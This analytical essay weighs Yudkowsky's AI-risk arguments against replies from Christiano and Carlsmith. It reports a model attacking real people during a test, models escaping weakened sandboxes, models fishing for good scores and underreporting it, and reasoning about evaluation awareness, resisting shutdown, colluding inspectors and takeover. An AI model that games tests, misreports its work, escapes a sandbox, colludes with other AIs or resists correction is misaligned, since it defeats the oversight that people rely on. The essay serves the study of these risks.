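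Some readers thought Viking was a poor example, since the engineers might have caught the mistake by trying the update on a copy of the lander on Earth. The Mars Observer is a better one. NASA launched it in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact 330 days later, three days before it was to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidizer vapors leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes, could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and knew the relevant laws of physics, but none of its tests on Earth could reproduce eleven months of weightlessness. Yudkowsky says the mission would have failed much sooner without this preparation.

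France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929, using what it had learned in the First World War. It left a gap at the Ardennes forest. French commanders thought a German army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through, which would give them time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through too fast for them, and France fell without a second chance to extend the forts.

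Yudkowsky uses France's defeat by Germany to answer people who take comfort in the gradual growth of AI. Gradual change helps only if people can respond at least as fast, and France had no time to build a new defensive line between the arrival of one German division and the next. He imagines a French official objecting beforehand that war isn't a single try, since there will be many battles, the Germans won't all arrive at once, and France has fought them before. These points are all true, but they would not have saved France, because it could learn from losing a battle but not from losing the war.

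One commenter used control theory to describe all three failures as systems that went off course faster than anyone corrected them. Viking lost its only channel for correction. The Mars Observer had no sensor to reveal the vapor. France misjudged both how fast the Germans would advance and how fast it could respond. This description is more useful than the analogies because it suggests what to measure in AI: how quickly a system's behavior can change, how soon developers would notice, and whether the AI can interfere with detection or repair.

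Several readers replied that the dispute is quantitative. Everyone agrees that people learn something from weak AIs and that a critical try may follow, but they disagree about how much of the learning will carry over, and three stories about other projects can't settle that. A reader who took Yudkowsky's side compared his critics to someone who is asked whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, and answers that selling pictures brings in money. That is a fair complaint about the critics the reader had in mind. But Yudkowsky's examples show only that a problem can remain very hard despite testing, experience and gradual change, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity will almost certainly fail.

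He expects AI to be worse than his examples because developers understand what goes on inside an AI far less well than NASA understood valves and gases, and because a superintelligence would differ from its predecessors more than space differs from a vacuum chamber. This is plausible, but it leaves open how much developers would need to know. They also have the advantage of being able to run a model many thousands of times before they rely on it, while each of these NASA probes flew once.

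Another difficulty is that both sides in a war get only one try, and one of them often wins. Germany's plan worked the first time. An unaligned AI that tried to take over would also be doing something new without a full rehearsal, and people might shut it down if it failed. A commenter asked whether this meant the first takeover attempt would probably fail. Both sides would have only one try, and we can't tell from this alone which is more likely to fail.

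The two sides don't face equal odds, however. People can't try again if they lose, but they may build another AI if the first one loses. The commenter who raised the comparison with war doubted that a failed takeover would durably prevent later attempts. The AI may also be able to choose when to act, while people may not know that the critical try has begun. But an AI that expects its makers to replace it soon might have to act before it is ready. If people survived a clumsy attempt, it would give them some of the best evidence about alignment they could get, and Carlsmith counts on being able to learn from such failures.

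### When an AI suspects a test

In Yudkowsky's simplest analogy, lending someone ten dollars doesn't reveal whether they would steal a billion, because a clever thief can work out when stealing is worthwhile. A test of an AI can fail in this way only if the AI notices the difference between a test and a real opportunity. Researchers call the ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness."

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, often tests models before their release. In one such test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技. The finding comes from AISI's work on how easily monitors can catch an AI doing something undesirable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that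 make such monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

A model that considers whether it is in a test hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. The figure also covers only tests, and its importance depends on how often the model has the same thought during real work. Suppose half of all runs are tests. If the model suspects a test in 96% of real runs too, its suspicion doesn't help it distinguish tests from real use, and a model that behaved well only when suspicious would usually behave well in real use. If it suspects a test in only 4% of real runs, then 96% of its suspicious runs are tests, and it could behave well in nearly all tests but differently in nearly all real runs.

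Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), describes how an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Anthropic models. But according to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. A model might behave better because it thinks someone is grading it, or worse because it thinks no real person will get hurt.

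The danger of the second kind of error became clear in July 2026, when an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real, uninvolved people during an AISI test of hacking ability. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that it used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) repeated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were part of the test. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so a simple mistake about what was real can't explain all of its behavior.

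The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of the test. Item 10 is about this uncertainty. Both explanations fit the test results, but if awareness is the reason, the improvement may disappear when a model believes the situation is real.

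Developers already rely on some lessons from earlier models applying to later ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the company's experience with earlier models as one reason its models are unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. It lists as limitations of this assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. If either is true, past experience would be a worse guide.

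As one response, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* recommends shifting the main effort from evaluation before release to staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts. The tests were different, so the rise from 29% to 96% isn't a measured trend. Live monitoring would let developers learn from a model's behavior in real use, but only as long as they could survive that behavior.

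The 2026 results support Yudkowsky's view that good behavior in tests may not carry over. They also give Christiano some support, because the problem has appeared in AIs that can't yet overpower humanity, while researchers still have time to study it. Researchers could give a model the same task twice, once when it believes the task is real and once when it believes the task is a test, and compare its behavior. This would measure one part of the gap between tests and real use. But in the most dangerous situation in item 14, an AI correctly believes it can defeat its makers, and a safe experiment can only test an AI that believes this falsely.

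## Why current training methods are judged unable to meet that requirement

Developers can't safely rehearse the situation that matters most, so they have to give an AI motives that will still hold when that situation arrives. In items 16 to 36 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to do this. His reasons amount to five obstacles, and a training method would have to overcome all of them.

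All five concern how AI is made today. Developers score a neural network's output with a formula called a loss function and use gradient descent to improve the score. For a chatbot, part of the score comes from people or other AIs rating its answers. The score depends only on what the network does, not on its reasons for doing it.

### Training for a goal need not produce an AI that holds it

In item 16, Yudkowsky draws another lesson from human evolution, that even very hard training on an exact score doesn't give a mind that score as its goal. Evolution shaped people to leave descendants without making most of them care about doing so. He expects gradient descent to find networks driven by something else that happens to go along with a good score during training.

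Suppose a company trains an assistant to answer customers' questions. It might get a helper that wants customers to get what they need, a rating-seeker that wants high marks, or an impostor that wants something unrelated but has worked out that the company will replace it unless it answers well. If all three give the same answers in training, they get the same score, so gradient descent doesn't favor the helper. The company would learn the difference later, when the rating-seeker found an easier way to get marks or the impostor no longer needed anyone's approval. Item 17 makes the general point that developers can score the behavior they observe but have no general method for putting a chosen motive into a network or confirming that it is there.

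In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts much of this. He agrees that training an AI to maximize a reward doesn't generally make it want the reward. He also agrees that above some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all do well in training, because doing well lets them keep their influence.

He objects to the comparison with natural selection because selection had no aim, while developers can shape training deliberately. He thinks animal breeding is a better analogy. He would expect people bred for friendliness and for accepting correction to be friendly and correctable across the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of these friendly people then ran the breeding program carefully, he thinks it might not break down until far beyond that range.

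Christiano's breeding analogy weakens the argument from evolution, but breeders select on behavior too. Someone in his program who was clever enough to understand it could act friendly in order to have children, which is what the impostor does. So the analogy shows that developers can steer a system's motives, but not that they can see them. Christiano says only that it suggests a "much more tentative conclusion" than Yudkowsky's.

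Carlsmith, in the sixth essay of his series on how to solve the alignment problem, thinks developers could partly make up for this blindness by observing models extensively. Psychologists can run only a few slow experiments on people, but developers can test a model in a huge variety of harmless situations at computer speed. If it blackmails someone in one of them, they can change one detail at a time until they find the trigger. They can also repeat the whole survey after every stage of training. People already decide whom to trust mainly from behavior.

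He also explains that fewer situations are harmless as AIs become more capable, so the survey would cover the fewest situations when developers most needed it. A sufficiently persuasive superintelligence, for example, might not be safe to talk to at all.

### No score reliably shows that an output is aligned

According to items 18 to 20, developers have no perfect way to score an AI's answers. Even if they had one, the first obstacle would remain. A rating depends on whether the rater *believes* an answer is good, so an AI can raise its rating by deceiving, pressuring or replacing the rater, as well as by giving better answers.

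A company might train a model to review software and have people rate 1,000 of its reports. The raters judge 950 of the cases correctly. In the other 50, the software has a flaw that they don't have time to find, so they always approve a confident report that it is safe and reject a report that it isn't. A model that always reports the truth would get 950 approvals, while a model that reports whatever the raters will approve would get all 1,000, so training favors the second model.

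If the 50 mistakes had been random slips, no model could have predicted them, and both would have scored about 950. But human errors are regular enough to learn. In item 20, Yudkowsky says the theory that best predicts people's ratings is a theory of the people that includes their mistakes.

Now suppose the company hires better raters, who get all 1,000 cases right. Both models score 1,000, so the ratings no longer distinguish them. A capable AI already has some understanding of how people judge things, and training can easily adapt this to predict ratings. So the AI can learn to please the raters even from flawless data.

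The company finds out which model it has only when it gives the model something new, such as the control software for a power grid, which is too large for any rater to follow. The truthful model would report the flaws it found. The other model would work out what a rater would approve and again report confidently that the software is safe. The two steps in this example come from a list of ten difficulties that Christiano included in his reply, partly to show that other researchers had been working on such problems at least as thoroughly as Yudkowsky.

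According to item 19, developers who avoid raters still can't score the AI directly on what happens in the world, because a score has to come through some instrument. For example, any picture a webcam could show in a safe world could also appear in an unsafe one. An AI that wanted only the right picture could get it by seizing the camera and everyone who might interfere with it.

Christiano agrees that there is probably no reward he would want an arbitrarily intelligent AI to pursue as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about judges that become smarter along with the AI they judge. In the example, the raters could use their own AI to point out flaws in the power grid software. He admits that the known methods of this kind seem to work only for questions that people could answer with much more computing power, and that this won't always be enough.

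Yudkowsky's argument also has a gap because, according to Carlsmith, nobody knows which faults in a score lead to which dangerous behavior. The software reviewer that learned to please its raters may well lie or cut corners elsewhere, but it wouldn't necessarily try to kill everyone as soon as it could. Yudkowsky is describing an AI that pursues high ratings as an end, by any means and without limit. Researchers can use models too weak to be dangerous to partly study whether flawed ratings produce that kind of AI or only an unreliable one.

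### Capabilities generalize further than alignment

In item 21, Yudkowsky argues that training corrects an AI's false beliefs but can leave bad goals in place. If an AI overestimates the strength of steel, its bridges will fail and training will correct the error. But if it wants to satisfy bridge inspectors and doesn't care whether bridges stand, it will design good bridges for as long as the inspectors are competent, so nothing will correct the goal. AIs with different training will converge on the strength of steel because there is one right answer, whereas countless possible goals are consistent in themselves and with everything the AI did in training.

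More speculatively, Yudkowsky says in item 22 that he believes general intelligence has a fairly simple core, which he thinks is why people could walk on the Moon although evolution never prepared them for it. If training finds this core, the AI's skills will extend to all kinds of unfamiliar problems. He sees no equally simple core of alignment for training to find, so an AI could be highly capable in a new situation without behaving as its makers trained it to.

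Christiano accepts a milder version of this argument. He thinks an AI learns how the world works and what its actions lead to more reliably than it learns a habit such as being nice. He also thinks that even an AI that imitated examples of kind behavior would eventually tend to imitate the process that produced them. A researcher who commented on Christiano's reply was unsure which of these an AI would learn, and wanted to know how it was trained before guessing.

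Christiano mainly objects that Yudkowsky is far too confident. He thinks many of Yudkowsky's points about generalization are roughly right, but not precise enough to support a conclusion several steps away. For example, an argument with five independent steps, each 80% likely to be right, has only about a 33% chance of being right at every step. Not every argument on the list depends on a series of steps, but this one does. It requires that there is a simple core of intelligence, that training will find it, that alignment has nothing similar, and that developers won't be able to correct the difference in time.

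The claim is also hard to test. Yudkowsky expects the split to come once an AI's capabilities begin to generalize far, so he can accept good behavior from current models without changing his mind. Christiano has offered to make predictions on any question where Yudkowsky expects his own reasoning to do better, and says people should be very skeptical if no such question exists. A theory about the late stages of AI development can be true without predicting anything earlier, but then its supporters can't cite recent events as confirmation.

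### Corrigibility conflicts with pursuing a goal

An AI with the wrong goals would be much less dangerous if it let people correct it. Yudkowsky objects in item 23 that instrumental convergence ("you can't bring the coffee if you're dead") gives such an AI a reason to resist correction.

In a simple model of the difficulty, an AI gives a value of 1 to finishing its task and 0 to failing, and there is a chance *p* that its operators will switch it off first. Its expected value is 1 − *p* if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables it. It will therefore disable the switch however small *p* is, provided that doing so doesn't reduce its expected value in some other way.

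Its makers could try to fix this by giving it a value *u* for being switched off. Leaving the switch alone is then worth (1 − *p*) + *pu*. If *u* is less than 1, the total is still less than 1, and the AI resists. If *u* is more than 1, the AI does best by getting itself switched off immediately. If *u* is exactly 1, the AI is indifferent to being switched off, so it has no reason to resist, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch or to put one in the next AI it helps build. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would accept being shut down without trying to cause it.

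In item 24, he accuses people of confusing two approaches to alignment. Developers could try to build a sovereign, an AI that wants exactly what humanity would want and so never needs correcting. He considers human values far too complicated to get right on the first try. Or they could build a corrigible AI, which doesn't share all human values but still lets people stop it. He thinks this is somewhat less hopeless, though it goes against what makes a mind effective. He compares it to training a system until it understands arithmetic, then insisting that as a special case 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer in training, but would very likely revert to ordinary arithmetic on new problems.

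Christiano thinks MIRI's failure shows little about how hard corrigibility is, because he doubts that MIRI could make much progress on most of the problems that established research fields solve routinely. Very few people had worked on corrigibility, so he thinks nobody yet knows how hard it is. He seems right about the failed search, but his argument doesn't address the simple model, which shows why the obvious repairs don't work on an agent that cares only about finishing its task.

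But an AI that has learned to follow instructions might never weigh being shut down against finishing its task. Carlsmith bases his approach on this possibility. Developers would first get an AI to follow instructions where failure is harmless and make sure that it isn't pretending. They would then establish that it will still follow instructions in dangerous situations, and finally give it instructions that rule out going rogue. He considers this last step comparatively easy, since almost any reasonable instructions would forbid sabotage or escape. The other steps need major scientific progress, and he isn't sure that his proposal deserves to be called a plan.

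Yudkowsky expects that some of the reasoning that leads an AI to resist correction will appear only at high levels of intelligence. Companies are also training AIs to finish longer and harder tasks, which gives them more practice at getting around obstacles. If that practice makes them more like the agent in the simple model, they could follow instructions less reliably just as they become dangerous. But the conflict in item 23 may hardly matter in practice if AIs can become very capable and still treat an instruction to stop as part of the task.

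### People can't read or check a stronger mind

Developers would worry less about these problems if they could look inside an AI and see its goals. Interpretability research tries to work out what a network is computing. Yudkowsky says in item 25 that people have no idea what is going on inside these networks, and that pictures of where a network directs its attention don't reveal whether it was planning to kill anyone.

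He doesn't think better tools would be enough, either. According to item 26, a company that discovered its model was plotting against it would still not know how to build a stronger model that wasn't. In item 27, he warns against training the plots away. Suppose a model could scheme in 100 ways, and a detector picks up 90 of them. If the company trains the model until the detector finds nothing, it may have removed the scheming or pushed the model into one of the other 10 ways, and the detector would give the same reading in both cases.

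Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability and largely ignorant of the field. In his view, Yudkowsky often shows that one use of a technique would fail, then dismisses every other use that future researchers might discover. For example, a company could keep a detector out of training and use it only to check the finished model.

The claim that no one knows what happens inside a network is also less true than it was in 2022, since Anthropic's researchers can now find signs in a model's internal states that it suspects it is being tested. They still can't determine its goals from those states. Carlsmith warns that very capable systems may think in concepts people can't grasp, and that some of what a network does may have no short explanation.

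In items 28 to 30, Yudkowsky argues that checking an AI's work can't replace reading its thoughts, because nobody could check a plan powerful enough to save the world before carrying it out. A smarter AI considers options that people wouldn't think of, and its plans take effect in a world that people only partly understand. He adds that if someone can foresee every effect of a plan, the AI that produced it is weaker than people in that field.

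Christiano replies that in almost every field of research, checking a result is much easier than producing it. Mathematics is the clearest case. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model behind both products took 30 hours to formalize the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, meaning to write it in a form that a computer can check. People can therefore trust the proof without trusting the model's motives.

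Few plans are like this. An engineer can test whether a new chip runs, but would find it much harder to rule out that its designer hid something in it. Christiano's point applies to honest work, and ordinary researchers rarely check for sabotage by someone much cleverer than they are. But Yudkowsky asks for more than people need, because they don't have to foresee every effect of a plan if they can carry it out in stages and stop when something looks wrong.

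In items 34 and 35, Yudkowsky also predicts that if people had AIs check each other, sufficiently intelligent ones would make a deal instead. An AI that designs microscopic machines could promise half of what it gains to the AI that inspects the designs. If each could reason reliably about the other's code, each could trust the other to keep the deal.

Christiano doubts that early AIs will be able to do this, because they will be as messy to one another as they are to us. Developers also don't have to rely on the AIs' loyalty. They can keep training the inspector to find convincing faults in other AIs' proposals, which selects against an inspector that lets things pass. This could work for faults that a human judge can recognize once someone points them out, but it wouldn't help with faults that no human could understand even after an explanation.

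### Fewer sandbox escapes in 2026

Developers sometimes run an AI in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate it. Yudkowsky argues in item 36 that this works only for fairly weak systems, because a stronger one could escape by manipulating the people who operate the sandbox. He thinks people understand their own minds so poorly that a superintelligence could manipulate them in ways they couldn't follow even if they saw the whole strategy. He compares them to someone from the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and still doesn't understand why the air comes out cold.

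Anthropic has tested a simpler question, whether its models try to escape a sandbox when they notice a gap in it. It deliberately weakened a sandbox and recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, did so in 3.3%, so the improvement isn't limited to one model. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from Mythos 5.2 as low.

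A rate of 3.1% matters for a system that works all day. Over 100 independent scenarios like these, the model would have about a 96% chance of going outside the sandbox at least once. But Anthropic designed the scenarios to leave a way out, and most ordinary work probably offers fewer opportunities to do so.

For someone who shares Christiano's outlook, this is how alignment should progress. Testers found a fault while it was survivable, and a few months later newer models showed much less of it. For Yudkowsky, the result fits three explanations. Mythos 5.2 may have become more respectful of limits, may have learned to avoid this kind of violation and little else, or may have recognized the test. Its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

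The two sides can therefore see the same drop and draw different conclusions without either making a logical error. Suppose both start out thinking the new models are equally likely to have better motives or only a patch. An optimist thinks better motives had a 90% chance of producing so large a drop and a patch only a 30% chance, so after seeing the drop, the optimist should be 75% confident that the motives are better. A pessimist who agrees on the 90% but gives the patch an 85% chance should be only 51% confident, and more results of the same kind will hardly change the pessimist's mind.

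Testers would learn more from behavior that nobody had trained. If Mythos 5.2 has better motives, it should also behave better in ways unrelated to sandboxes, such as admitting mistakes that a user wouldn't notice. That improvement should be much smaller if training only patched its sandbox behavior.

### Whether AI can solve the problem first

Christiano's broadest hope is that AI will become very useful for alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He expects AIs to contribute in small ways at first, by suggesting ideas, finding problems with them and proposing changes. He expects that by the time AIs can double the pace of AI research, they can also greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that the problem would remain, since AIs might fail at it just as people have. After a reader objected, he withdrew a stronger claim that AI would make human contributions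 to alignment obsolete while it was still worse than people in many ways.

His threshold no longer looks distant. METR, a research organization that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) explains that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the reason, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On that estimate, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI has made it about two-thirds faster.

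These numbers are uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

METR's Thomas Kwa had reached a similar figure in another way. Anthropic had reported that its researchers were producing about eight times as much code. If coding used to take half their time, then by one standard economic formula their total research output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa assumes the new code is worth as much per line as the old, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

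Pessimists find these results alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks AI could be fully improving itself within about a year. If this happens so soon, he thinks it will probably go badly and may well kill everyone. He notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

Christiano's hope depends more on the speed of alignment research relative to everything else than on either speed alone. Suppose that without AI's help, companies would need six years to build a dangerous AI and researchers would need eight to learn how to align it. If AI doubles both speeds, the dangerous AI arrives in three years and the solution in four, a year too late. If AI doubles the speed of AI development but makes alignment research only 1.3 times as fast, the solution is more than three years late. Alignment research would have to become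 at least 2.7 times as fast for the solution to be ready in time. METR measured how quickly models improve at tasks with clear answers, so its estimate doesn't show whether alignment research has sped up.

Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI is much weaker at research without a clear answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training method. Each had 3,000 hours on specialized AI training chips and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their methods with one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed down training. Its improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. In the longer report behind the article, Owen (2026) puts Claude Fable 5 at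 2%, practically no improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, and their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. This is the same problem, on a small scale, as the software reviewer that learned what its raters would approve. It also supports Christiano's view, since the human researchers checked the work and caught the problem. But they had to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of having an AI do the research.

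Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out while Epoch AI was preparing the results, and had probably seen the human method in training. Astra did best by partly reconstructing that method but still fell short, so carrying out a known idea remains difficult too. Owen and Bye say progress has been exceptionally fast and models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

In November, Hong found that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra did real tasks from Epoch AI's own work to the standard it expects of an employee. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do when success is easy to verify and what it can do on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities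 are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Some alignment research produces results that are easy to check, and some doesn't. An AI that looks for prompts that make another model misbehave can show that it has succeeded by producing one. An AI that argues that a model's good behavior will last when the model becomes much smarter can't so easily show that it is right, and a wrong argument may look as good as a right one until somebody relies on it. Companies that want more capable models can usually measure their progress with a benchmark. If AI continues to help most where success is easy to measure, it will speed up capabilities work more than the part of alignment that worries Yudkowsky.

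The same weakness could also delay the danger. Epoch AI's task was to make models more capable, not safer, and the AIs did badly at it. If companies need that kind of invention to reach superintelligence, AI will first have to become much better at open-ended research. Researchers might then have time to use those better AIs on alignment. That time would be short if progress continued at the pace METR describes, and researchers would have to check the work of systems that have already presented chance results as progress.

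## Using an aligned AI to stop other developers

Suppose one company overcomes all these obstacles and has a powerful AI that does what its makers intend. Other developers still have their own computers, and some care less about safety. In items 4 to 9 of his list, Yudkowsky argues that one of them will eventually build an unaligned AI unless somebody stops them all. He also argues that any AI able to stop them could kill everyone if its alignment failed.

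In item 4, he guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Each would then have to get alignment right, and more developers would follow as computing power became cheaper. In a comment on Soares's essay *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* (2022), Bensinger expects this trend to continue, if nobody prevents it, until individual consumers can use an ordinary personal computer to train an AGI that destroys the world.

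On this reasoning, a single failure is fatal even in a world that already has aligned AIs. If those AIs could contain an unaligned one, one success at alignment would be worth much more than Yudkowsky allows.

### From a time limit to a pivotal act

Yudkowsky says in item 4 that people can't simply agree not to build AGI, because graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train most AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. If all the large developers held back, smaller ones would still become able to build it later. He says this time limit would disappear only if progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He mentioned such a halt only in passing in 2022, but he and Soares now ask for something close to it.

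Item 5 is about developers who hope to stay safe by building only weak AI. Yudkowsky says a sponge is also very safe, but building one doesn't stop a careless rival from destroying the world six months later. His example of such a rival is Facebook's AI research group, whose leaders openly scorned talk of AGI safety.

He concludes in item 6 that while only a few projects have AGI, one of them must use it for a pivotal act. His stand-in example is disabling all the world's GPUs, which he intends as a slight overestimate of the power required. He doesn't advocate this, and he thinks it would be needlessly hard to align an AI for it. He chose it partly because he considers all the known candidates politically unacceptable and wanted one he could honestly disown. He also tests alignment proposals by asking whether they would work on a system this powerful, and he finds that many clever-sounding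 ones fail.

People had looked for a "pivotal weak act", something a harmless AI could do that would still stop all other developers. Yudkowsky says in item 7 that no such act exists. If a task were easy enough for a harmless AI, people should be able to do it already. They can't, because the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about equally capable. An AI that can stop them has to do things that people weren't close to working out themselves.

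Yudkowsky argues in item 8 that developers can't give a powerful AI only the abilities its one task requires, because those abilities also work on other tasks, just as any good method of driving red cars also works on blue ones. In item 9, he concludes that the builders must therefore run an AI that could kill everyone and rely on its design to prevent this. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while people maintain the features that keep its core from melting down.

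### Too weak to help or strong enough to kill

Suppose that, on a scale of AI ability from 0 to 100, an unaligned AI becomes lethal at 60 and an AI needs to reach 80 to stop every other developer by itself. A project that stays at 50 is safe from its own AI but can't stop the others, and to reach 80 it has to get alignment right on the first critical try. If the two thresholds were reversed, a project could run its AI at 70 and stop its rivals without ever facing a critical try. Yudkowsky claims that they can't be reversed.

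He doesn't prove this, and his example of the cars is an easy case because driving a red car takes the same skill as driving a blue one. An AI can have some superhuman abilities without the skills for a takeover. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins very well but can't plan one. But an AI that could overcome determined opponents all over the world would have to understand people, institutions and computers. It is hard to see how it could do so without the skills that a takeover requires, so item 8 is probably right about an act that large.

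Item 7 is weaker. People often don't do things they are able to do because they haven't agreed to do them. A harmless AI might change this by making it easier to see the danger or to check whether others are keeping a promise. Yudkowsky mocks the idea that GPT-4 could improve public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter. He says this would be cool but wouldn't stop anyone, and he is surely right. Help with checking an agreement is a better candidate, but it would work only if governments wanted an agreement, and then they would be the ones stopping the other developers.

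One reader of Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, described this as a tradeoff between technical and political ability, in which a plan with less of one needs more of the other. On the imaginary scale, political support lowers the level the AI needs to below 80. If most governments supported the plan, the AI might only have to help inspectors, which it could perhaps do at 30.

A project could also overestimate its strength. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that AI will advance slowly enough that the first AGI won't be capable of anything as decisive as Yudkowsky's example and will have to use more conventional methods. A weak attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear conflict. An AI at 70 on the scale could therefore help cause a catastrophe while doing exactly what its makers asked.

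Bensinger has looked for acts that are less destructive and easier to align. He suggested using AGI to build fast computer emulations of human brains, then running thousands of copies of the best thinkers. The copies might be able to track AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. A commenter called aogara found this much more reasonable than the GPU example, but wasn't confident that an AI could build the emulations before some AI became lethal, because the work would probably need experiments on human brains. Bensinger's idea may lower the 80, but nobody has shown that the new figure would be below 60.

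### Many contributions instead of one act

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AIs can reduce the risk in several ways, none of which has to be decisive. They can speed up alignment research, help show people convincingly how dangerous an unaligned AI would be, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs had already secured most of the world's badly defended computers, an escaped AI would have fewer to seize.

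Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% a year and four such contributions each reduce it by 30%. The risk falls to about 2.4% a year, and humanity's chance of surviving the next 20 years rises from 12% to about 62%, even though each contribution would fail Yudkowsky's test because none of them stops a careless rival. But a constant risk of 2.4% a year would still lead to catastrophe eventually, and cheaper computing would tend to push the risk back up. Christiano's approach works in the long run only if safety improves faster than dangerous abilities spread, or if it gains enough time for a more permanent solution.

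The outcome depends partly on how well aligned AIs can defend against unaligned ones. aogara expects governments and large companies to stay well ahead of individuals. They wouldn't have to prevent every dangerous AI from being built at home, because they could contain it afterward by denying it resources and exposing its plans. One of Critch's readers suggested, in a comment they later withdrew, that an aligned AI could also deter attacks and help rivals reach compromises. In the exchange that followed, the side arguing for defense admitted that attack is often easier, though an aligned AI with a large and growing lead might make up for this. Less careful projects may also overtake the aligned AI if safety work is slow, which would leave the defense weaker than the attack.

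Yudkowsky's case is strong if one escaped AI can do irreparable harm before anyone reacts, because even a 99% effective defense would eventually fail, but weaker if an AI needs months of access to money, laboratories and computers that other AIs are guarding. How far thought can replace experiment determines both how easily an AI could overpower humanity and how much small contributions are worth.

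### A project that every state would fear

Christiano also objects to the political effects of a pivotal act. Many of the acts Yudkowsky discusses require an AI company to gain overwhelming power and then use it for a fairly limited purpose, such as restricting access to powerful computers. But the same power would let the company dictate a new world order. Existing states would see that power as a threat to their existence, and Christiano thinks they would be right.

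The threat would also have to last because, as Bensinger says, a pivotal act fails if it only delays disaster. Governments could rebuild whatever a company had destroyed, so the company would have to keep stopping them for years. This would take much more power than the word "act" suggests, which strengthens Christiano's objection.

He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly, and how forcefully governments would respond to the possibility. A government that learned of the plan would have strong reasons to seize the company before its AI was ready. This could stop even a project with a perfectly aligned AI.

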